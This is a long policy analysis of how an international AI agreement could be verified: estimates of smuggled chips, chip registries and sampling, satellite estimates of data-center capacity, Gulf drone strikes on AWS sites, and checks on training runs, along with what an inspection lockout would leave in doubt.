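Congress may add something closer to a stock record. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Companies could comply with inspections, sworn statements or chips that signal their position (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). A sworn statement would be of little use to a monitor, since it is a declaration the monitor has to check. The act would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself.

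### How far the estimates of unrecorded chips diverge

Chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls are the best-studied gap in these records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first method adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the chips each might handle in a year. The first gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

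Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the two methods gives a narrower range than either alone. That is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent, but both methods use some of the same cases.

Other estimates vary more widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. At the high end, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that banned chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model.

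| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, converted by Tom's Hardware | "Recent years" | None given | 1.5 to 2.1 million chips |

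The middle two rows agree more closely than independent estimates would be expected to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its grey-market method on CNAS's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and cites recent court cases amounting to less than half of one percent, but court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

Official trade statistics don't settle the matter. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about six times the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

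Even one company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing in Southeast Asia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000 (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since checked more warehouses and now claims to have located "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and denies smuggling any chips.

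Outsiders can't confirm that the 50,000 chips were all in warehouses, though they may have been. Nvidia sold the chips and also did the audit, and it has published no list of serial numbers, so outsiders can't match the chips it found later against the ones it had missed. A monitor that used Nvidia's revised count as a baseline would have to take the company's word for it.

The same problem would arise on a much larger scale if inspectors arrived in China tomorrow. Even if China declared every chip it has, the inspectors could not tell that declaration from one that left out several hundred thousand chips.

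### How a count would be built

The most detailed published plan is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI. The plan's simpler version needs no new technology. Each country reports which data centers house AI chips, identifies and counts the chips, and keeps a registry of their owners and locations. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If chips could disappear between visits, the monitor adds cameras and controls at the perimeter. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would make all of this easier, and companies could still own chips housed in somebody else's building.

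The plan is weakest on chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart write that millions exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They hope that new laws and the small number of manufacturers would help inspectors find "a significant fraction" of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a search that combines supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Neither paper claims that such a search would find every chip, and nobody has tried one.

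New chips are easier to count because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so a monitor could record each chip's identity at the plant. The monitor then needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who holds the chip until it reaches a declared data center. Other companies package the chips, build them into servers and resell them, and the record has to show who handed them over and who received them at each step.

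Records of who has the chips can be wrong at either end of the supply chain. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC could have counted those chips perfectly and still recorded the wrong customer. Further down the chain, US prosecutors allege that some servers sold to a Southeast Asian company went on to China, and that the sellers showed auditors substitute machines and moved identification labels. So inspectors can't rely on labels alone.

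Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them better than a label can. A chip can use its key to answer a challenge that no other chip could answer correctly. The key would also allow remote checks of a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. But if somebody extracts the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state, and they expect secure versions to take at least two years. They think a separate tamper-proof module could be ready sooner, with one to two years of development and about another year to make it in quantity and fit it to existing chips.

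Until such hardware exists, the count depends on physical access, which a host state can stop in a day.

### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium at an enrichment plant. They are separate objects, so counting them avoids the measurement error that leaves kilograms of uranium in doubt. The books for a hall of chips should balance exactly, like those for a store of fuel assemblies. Each chip can also be identified individually, while one kilogram of uranium at a given enrichment is much like another. Inspectors who return after a gap can therefore learn which chips are missing as well as how many.

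A state also can't increase its stock of chips without a factory or a supplier. At the enrichment plant in the earlier example, each month without monitoring added up to 50 kg to the amount that might have been made unseen, but an ordinary data center adds no chips to the stock. China is the main exception, because Huawei designs AI chips and Chinese plants make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately uses a generous assumption of 2 million Huawei AI chips in 2026. A monitor needs a generous figure to set an upper limit, and at that rate six months without monitoring would leave up to 1 million chips in doubt. Those chips would be much weaker than Nvidia's, and even on these assumptions Huawei's output for the whole year would equal only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

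Other differences make the monitor's job harder. Stolen uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, have no notable physical attributes and look like other computers from a distance. A diverted chip also needs no conversion and works as soon as it has power, cooling and a network.

A chip count can also misstate how much computing a state has. Epoch AI converts Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated chips into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were newer models. A state could replace newer chips with older ones without changing the total, so the registry has to record the model as well as the count. It also needs a rule for whose account a rented chip belongs to. Megaspeed's data centers were in Southeast Asia, but its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The usual nuclear agreement covers material on a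 state's territory or under its control abroad, and rented computing power doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Finally, chips wear out, and companies sell and replace them. A state can easily say that a missing chip failed, but it can't blame decay for a missing cylinder of uranium, because uranium-235 decays too slowly.

### A balance with 10,000 failures in it

Suppose an agreement is in force and inspectors have verified 100,000 chips in a state that has no chip factory. The state then shuts them out for a year. During that year it declares 20,000 deliveries. When the inspectors return they find 110,000 chips, and the state says the other 10,000 failed. The balance is the same sum as for uranium:

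100,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 − 110,000 = 0

Nothing is unaccounted for on paper. But another history fits the inspectors' findings equally well.

| | The state's account | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Declared deliveries | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failed | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| Moved to an undeclared site | 0 | 6,700 |
| Found afterwards | 110,000 | 110,000 |

The inspectors would naturally check whether 10,000 failures in a year is plausible. If the deliveries arrived evenly over the year, the state had about 110,000 chips on average, so 10,000 failures would be about 9% of them. The next table shows how many failures the inspectors would accept at different annual rates. The rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not measurements of any chip.

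| Assumed failures per year | Failures expected | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 8,900 |
| 3% | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 5% | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| 9% | 9,900 | 100 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the failure rate. If chips fail independently of each other, chance would move the 3,300 in the second row by only a hundred or so either way. Uncertainty about the rate matters much more. The rate varies with the chip's model and age, the cooling and how hard the operator runs it, and a bad batch or a cooling accident can destroy many chips at once. The monitor would need figures from comparable data centers outside the host state's control, or from the manufacturer's warranty returns. It would also need to know what the operator counts as a failure. Many faults stop a job without ruining the chip, and a state that counted every such fault could honestly report 10,000 failures while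 still owning most of the chips.

A longer gap makes it easier to believe a claim that missing chips failed. If 3% of chips fail each year, a stock of 110,000 would lose about 9,900 in three years, so 10,000 failures would look ordinary.

Inspectors can do more than argue about failure rates. A dead chip still has a serial number, so they can ask to see the 10,000. If the state can show them 7,000, and the manufacturer confirms that these are the chips on the list and no longer work, 3,000 remain in doubt. The manufacturer, usually in another country, will have a record of any that were returned under warranty. If the state says it scrapped the rest, the inspectors may believe the explanation but can no longer test it, as happened to the team in South Africa after the weapons documents were destroyed.

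Inspectors can also use the serial numbers to identify which chips are missing. Ordinary failures should be spread across sites and concentrated in older or more heavily used machines. If most of the missing chips were the newest model and came from one building, ordinary failure would be a poor explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that servers built around the A100, a five-year-old Nvidia chip, have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000, so a state would have little reason to discard working A100s just because they are old. If the state says it sold the missing chips, the buyer should be able to show them.

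How much an unexplained remainder matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Nuclear inspectors compare a remainder with the significant quantity, but chips have no agreed equivalent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. The US rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might join others in a large training run. If the chips were H100s, a remainder of 6,700 would exceed all three figures, and a remainder of 100 would exceed only the first.

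So far the deliveries have been taken on trust, but inspectors can check them better than they can check production inside a closed enrichment plant, because the chips came from abroad and the manufacturers and exporters have their own records of the 20,000. Those records won't show a delivery that reached the state through somebody who hid the destination. Such chips could go straight to an undeclared site without changing any line of the balance.

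New arrivals could also quickly outnumber failed chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40,000 a month. At that pace, it would take little more than a week for 10,000 to arrive, as many as are in dispute. The lockout would not be the only cause, since chips reached China in those numbers when there was no monitoring. But it would stop inspectors from following up reports of new arrivals while the evidence was fresh.

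### What sampling can find

Inspectors would not need to check all 100,000 chips in the opening stock. The sampling formula given earlier for uranium cylinders works for chips too. Suppose the inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing if 1,000 of the listed chips, or 1%, are absent. They pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips:

n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230

If they are worried about smaller losses, the work grows quickly.

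| Chips absent out of 100,000 | Checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one absence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,280 |
| 16 | 13,400 |
| 1 | 90,000 |

The third row uses the limit of 16 that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites. A limit that low would be expensive to verify by sampling alone, so the monitor would need cameras or tamper-proof hardware to show that chips had not been moved.

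The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage loss barely depends on the size of the stock. About 230 checks would also detect a 1% loss from 1 million chips, but that loss would be 10,000 chips.

These figures are correct only if a check always reveals a missing chip. If a substitute machine fooled inspectors half the time, they would need about 460 checks to detect the 1% loss. Inspectors also need to choose the serial numbers themselves, after the state has committed to its list, and to see the chosen chips before anyone can move them between sites.

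Sampling would work even better on the disputed failures. In the table with two histories, 6,700 of the 10,000 chips that the state called dead were running somewhere else. If the inspectors asked to see three of the 10,000, chosen at random, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would be a chip the state couldn't produce. The state might then say it had scrapped the missing chips, but it would have to commit to that story and show where and when.

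As with uranium, sampling the items on a list can't reveal items that were never on it. If the state had 50,000 more chips at an undeclared site, inspectors could check all 110,000 chips it showed them and find each in its place.

Finding undeclared chips requires other evidence, which has so far been thin. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned Nvidia chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because Nvidia's monitoring software had exposed them. According to Tom's Hardware, Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for secret data centers would be unreliable for small stocks but might work above about 50,000 chips, where the building and its power supply become hard to hide.

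## What a gap would do to knowledge of data-center capacity

At about 1.5 kW per chip, 50,000 chips need some 75 MW of electricity and a large building with matching cooling. A monitor could therefore keep following a state's big data centers by satellite if the state shut inspectors out. But the monitor could not see inside them, and the state could change their contents a great deal without altering the buildings.

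### Power, chips and compute

For an AI agreement, a data center's megawatts would matter less than the chips installed there and the compute they can deliver. The power figure is also ambiguous, because it can mean total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, or IT power, the part that reaches the computers. Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. A site with 300 MW of total power might therefore have 250 MW for its computers or only 214 MW, so an agreement would have to specify whether states declare total or IT power.

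A building may also have room and power for more chips than it holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that a site in Inner Mongolia uses about 76% of its rack space, the rate reported for the surrounding district.

Usable compute depends on the chip model and how the operator has linked the chips. Fast connections let 100,000 chips train one model together, while the same chips without them are mainly useful for many smaller jobs. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format it believes most large training runs use. The result is an upper limit because real jobs run slower.

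In August 2026 Horinger had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had 237 MW and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. The Omaha site had about 40% more power than Horinger but nearly two and a half times the compute.

### What an outsider can still see

Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by three features. The chips give off so much heat that cooling units usually stand on the roof or around the building. Rows of diesel generators stand ready for power cuts, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate the power from them:

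IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At one Google building in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, put cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure stated in a permit.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's results came to between 77% and 118% of other figures for the same sites. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it put a site at 250 MW, the true value would probably be between about 180 and 350 MW. The error at an unfamiliar site could be larger, because Epoch AI tuned its model on the figures it used for comparison, some of which were also estimates. It once put a Microsoft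 building in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 GW because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

Much of this evidence would survive a gap, because a monitor can look up old satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph sites often, and their images are free, so a monitor could later establish roughly when a state had cleared land or finished a roof. Counting fans takes much sharper images, which are scarcer. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger. In May 2026 one building there was almost complete. By 18 August, coloured blurs showed that some of its fans were turning, and Epoch AI raised its estimate of the site's compute from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The building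 could have started up at any time in those three months.

A government can also interrupt the supply of images. During the fighting in the Gulf in July 2026, the US government asked two American satellite companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, to limit their images of the region, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, citing a Bloomberg investigation. Epoch AI buys images from Vantor. A monitor that depended on such companies could lose its images in the same crisis that shut out its inspectors.

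In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the most advanced AI suits international oversight because it needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, which only five to ten companies can afford. The largest sites fit that description, but they don't hold all of the world's AI compute. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of that compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is missing because the database deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also says that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. At 1.5 kW per chip, a site just under that size could power more than 60,000 chips.

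Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main verification methods, which they consider more robust. A monitor would also have to defend its reading of the images to a state that disputed it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not detail how to analyse the images.

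### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment also need power, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to allow for them when it has no data sheet for the server. That gives about 1.2 kW per chip. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to just under 1.5 kW. A cluster of 200,000 such chips, very large by the standards of 2025, would then need about 300 MW:

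200,000 chips × 1.5 kW = 300 MW

An outsider who estimates that a site draws 300 MW can calculate that it holds 200,000 chips only by knowing which model they are. Suppose the operator replaces them with a newer model that draws twice the power and does four times the calculation. The site would still draw 300 MW, but it would hold 100,000 chips with the computing power of 400,000 old ones, twice as much as before.

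The next table shows how much this matters for a site with 250 MW of IT power, or about 300 MW in total. It uses the compute per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's figures for the two sites above.

| If the site resembled | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Compute at 250 MW (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 480 | 119,000 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 840 | 210,000 |
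| Google Omaha, as projected for late 2028 | 2,290 | 572,000 |

The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. Next to that, an error of 1.4 in the power estimate is small.

Going by the table, if inspectors left the Omaha-like site in September 2026 and returned two years later, the operator could have raised its compute by roughly 360,000 H100-equivalents without putting up a new building. That is an upper limit, and it assumes the state can get the chips. Trade and factory records might show that it couldn't, and for China those records would probably matter more than the power supply. Even so, a state can't run more chips than its substations and generators can power. Newer chips might also force the operator to change the cooling, which analysts could notice.

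Epoch AI usually infers the model of chip from what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. This is sensible for Google, because analysts can follow its supply of chips. It is much less useful for a state suspected of buying chips in secret, because the monitor doesn't know what the state has bought. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI doesn't use its figure for the number of chips xAI owns to estimate what xAI's data centers contain, because it derived that figure from its analysis of those data centers. Similarly, a monitor that tested a state's chip registry against capacity estimates based on the same registry would learn nothing about whether the registry was accurate.

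Small removals would be invisible from outside. Taking 10,000 of the 200,000 chips would cut the load by 15 MW, or 5%, and the state could fill the empty racks with ordinary servers. A monitor also could not see whether the state had rewired the network, or what the chips had been running, which matters for the record of training runs.

Meters inside the building would provide better evidence than satellites if they kept recording during the gap. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a data center's declared work with the total compute estimated from readings such as power use, to find any compute that is unaccounted for. But they list predicting an AI workload's power use as an open research problem, and someone still has to design or choose suitable sensors.

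### Checking the building against its plans

IAEA inspectors walk through a nuclear plant with the drawings to check it against the design the state has declared. The agency calls this design information verification, and it continues from construction until the plant is decommissioned. Inspectors use the verified design to decide where to measure material and where to put seals and cameras. If the operator adds a pipe that bypasses a measuring point, the instruments can work perfectly and still miss what flows through the pipe. This is why the agency wanted to see the drawings of Iran's plant at Isfahan even when it could not visit.

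The same practice would suit data centers, though no international agreement has used it. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive continuing reports on how the chips are used. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports matched what they found. Scher and colleagues would go further and give inspectors ongoing physical access, at least until chips have built-in tamper-resistant monitoring. A data center's declared design would need to include the floor plan, every power feed, the cooling, the position of each rack and the network connecting the racks.

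Inspectors returning after a gap would have to treat that design as out of date until they had checked it. How much they had to redo would depend on what the state had changed.

| Change during the gap | Visible from outside? | What inspectors would redo |
|---|---|---|
| New hall or extension | Usually | Check the new floor plan and count every chip in the hall |
| New grid connection or generators | Usually, if above ground | Trace all the power feeds and check that each one passes through a meter |
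| Newer chips in existing racks | Rarely | Identify chips by model and recalculate the site's compute |
| New links between halls or sites | No | Trace the network and reassess which chips can work together |
| Chips replaced by ordinary servers | No | Check the racks against the chip registry and follow up missing serial numbers |

An altered feed is the most troublesome of these for the old record. Suppose a meter on the original feed ran throughout the gap and shows a steady 300 MW. If the operator had added a second feed of 100 MW, the meter's record would be genuine but would cover only three quarters of the site's electricity. Inspectors would have to find out when the second feed went live. Construction images or the grid company's records might show this, but the host state would usually control the grid company.

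A state may have good reasons to guard these plans. In Iran, the dispute over a few pages describing the interior of Fordow arose from the fear that inspectors' papers would help an attacker. Since the attacks of 2026, governments have had the same reason to worry about data centers. Officials in the United Arab Emirates have suggested building data centers underground, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. That would protect them from drones and hide the buildings that analysts now photograph, although the heat would still have to come out somewhere.

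### Data centers hit in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it (AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). This was the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data center (Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

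Iran struck two sites in Bahrain again in July. Coarse Sentinel-2 images confirmed damage at both, but a geospatial analyst told Bloomberg that the images did not show how extensive it was. Clubic nevertheless reported in its headline that Iran had destroyed the data centers. Amazon declined to comment.

In September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the UAE (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). A zone is one or more data centers set apart from the others in the region. Work continued on the other two UAE zones. The Wall Street Journal infers from the length of the outage that the damage was severe. That is probably right, but an outage is weak evidence about the condition of the servers, because a hall without power or cooling is offline even if all its servers work.

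The AP, Reuters and Wall Street Journal reports don't give the number of servers or chips lost. AWS had no duty to publish it and doesn't usually disclose even how many data centers it has. These were cloud sites, smaller than the data centers companies build for AI, so the case is weak evidence of how many AI chips a strike would destroy. But it shows how little outsiders can learn about the contents of a damaged building, even when the owner is a listed company with no evident reason to mislead.

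Under an AI agreement, the contents of a damaged data center would matter a great deal. Suppose the registry lists 20,000 chips in a 30 MW hall, a drone sets the hall on fire while inspectors are locked out, and the state reports all 20,000 chips destroyed. Satellite images show a burnt roof and stopped fans, but they would look the same if the fire had ruined 12,000 chips and the operator had moved the other 8,000. Even an honest operator would want to rescue the surviving chips, since servers and networks make up about two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of a data center's cost.

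The registry at least limits the doubt to 20,000 chips. If the monitor had only estimated the number of chips from the cooling equipment, without ever counting them, the usual uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 would put the number anywhere from about 14,000 to 28,000, even if the monitor guessed the chip model correctly.

When inspectors return, they can count the wrecked chips and ask the manufacturer to match any serial numbers that are still legible. But a burnt chip can't respond to a cryptographic challenge, and fire may have destroyed its markings. Uranium in rubble is easier to account for, because inspectors can still measure its U-235. Repairs, which any company would make, can also remove evidence. AWS is "working on replacing the affected infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. If an operator in a monitored state replaced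 the servers in a damaged hall before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find new servers in a repaired building and would have only the operator's disposal records to show what had happened to the old ones.

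## What a gap would do to the record of training runs

Even a burnt-down data center leaves wrecked chips to count, but a training run leaves no lasting sign on the chips that ran it. A chip used to train a model in March looks the same in April as one used to answer customers' questions. Spent reactor fuel and uranium tails, by contrast, keep evidence of past production for years. Unless somebody arranged beforehand to log the work, the best evidence of a training run is the model itself, a file that the state can copy, hide or delete.

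A run leaves some traces elsewhere. It uses electricity, it occupies staff for months, and developers keep records for their own purposes. After a lockout, though, the host state controls nearly all of those traces.

### Checking a run while monitoring works

During training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change the weights so that the model does better on it, make the change and move on to the next batch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Anyone who has two successive checkpoints, the data used between them and the code can redo that stretch of the run and see whether the first checkpoint leads to the second.

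Researchers proposed this kind of check in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, and two proposals from 2023 tried to make it work against a dishonest developer. In Yonadav Shavit's scheme, chips would securely log values as they worked, and inspectors would check the logs of a sample of chips against the developer's account of the run. Choi and colleagues added defences against forged records in their work on proof of training data. For example, the developer must use random starting weights and a random order of data, so it can't arrange the data to steer the weights towards a result chosen in advance. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as a real one would.

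The 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues combines such checks with others in six layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The monitor has to establish that the runs a state declares happened as described and that there were no others, which correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. The system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to get round.

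Inspectors would not have to redo a whole run. Suppose a developer has saved 1,000 checkpoints and has invented 50 of the stretches between them. By the sampling formula used for uranium cylinders and chips, inspectors would have a 90% chance of redoing at least one false stretch if they picked 45 at random:

n ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/50)) ≈ 45

Recomputing 45 of a training run's 1,000 stretches takes 4.5% of the original computation. But a state could join the records of two different runs, which might leave a single false stretch at the join, and those 45 checks would have only a 4.5% chance of hitting it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend fully recomputing a few stretches and running tests that take little computation on all of them, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

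A recomputation is also harder to judge than a weighing. Two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, so the verifier needs the original starting weights. Even those may not be enough, because different chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long run, such differences can accumulate into different final weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating.

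The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, with the same trade-off as in a uranium plant's material balance. *OVIG* (2026) sets its limits according to how many steps the verifier replays at a time. It deals with a customer who pays an outside provider for post-training (further training of an existing model), and its check depends on evidence the provider hands over afterwards.

Developers won't give a foreign inspector their weights and code, so the recomputation would have to run on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

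### Telling training from other work

Recomputation can confirm a training run that the state has declared, but to find an undeclared one, the monitor has to know what the chips are doing the rest of the time. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict training but allow inference (the use of a finished model), so inspectors would have to tell the two apart, preferably without seeing the developer's secrets.

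Two tests in 2026 suggest this is possible on a small scale. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, about 117 chip-hours in all, and their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When they disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. Their largest machines had eight chips. The method also depends on the operator being unable to switch off or falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protective hardware.

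In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A detector that had never seen the disguise being tested caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The monitor would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

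Small error rates matter a great deal at the scale of a data center. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3% of non-training work for training. At that rate, it would flag about 3,000 chips in a hall of 100,000 doing only inference. Inspectors couldn't dismiss those as false alarms, because 3,000 H100s could do nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in six months, several times the estimated total for some well-known models. Repeated readings would clear many of the flagged chips, unless some kind of non-training work always resembles training.

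Network monitoring is less advanced. Taps could log a sample of the data passing between chips for comparison with what the declared work should produce. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but not whether the declared work obeys the rules.

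None of these methods is ready for use between rival states. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expected that a state could circumvent the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and thought that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. The 2026 tests made progress on one part of the problem, but they used one chip or eight, far fewer than 100,000.

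### Logs that arrive late

Suppose an agreement is in force, and a state with 100,000 chips shuts inspectors out for 180 days. When it lets them back in, it hands over checkpoints, data and code for the whole period. The monitor has to find out whether these records are genuine, and then whether they are complete.

A monitor can detect later changes to a record with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system for small models that classify images or tables of data, which records hashes and signatures during training for a verifier to check afterwards. If the monitor had received hashes throughout the 180 days, it could compare them with the files. If the lockout had stopped the hashes too, the state could calculate them for whatever files it liked, and a hash made on the last day would show only that the file hadn't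 changed since then.

A developer can send intermediate results to the monitor during the run, which proves that they existed by the date it sent them. The monitor can also supply a random number that the developer has to work into the run, which proves that the later results did not exist before the monitor supplied the number. Both methods require some contact during the run.

A lockout also removes one of the better defences against forgery. Inventing a convincing record takes computing power, and under normal monitoring the inspectors would know that the state had little to spare. After the state had spent 180 days alone with 100,000 chips, they could no longer assume this. The state could even carry out a second, harmless run in full and present its records. Every step would recompute correctly, because the run really took place, but the records would not show what the chips were used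 for the rest of the time.

So genuine logs are of limited use unless they account for most of what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One version of it converts each verified run into the chip-hours it should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = operations in the run ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in useful calculation. It falls short of 100% mainly because chips spend time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic long used for training, or 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. If the state proves that it carried out a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the run accounts for about 111 million chip-hours. But 100,000 chips provide 432 million chip-hours in 180 days, so the inspectors still know nothing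 about the other 321 million, almost three quarters of the total.

The state might answer that the run took 278 million chip-hours because utilisation was only 20%. That could be true, but the same answer could also hide 167 million chip-hours of something else. Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor assume the developer worked efficiently, and they acknowledge that an honest but less skilled developer might then be unable to account for its chips. They suggest offering that developer technical help, but this can't improve a run that is already over.

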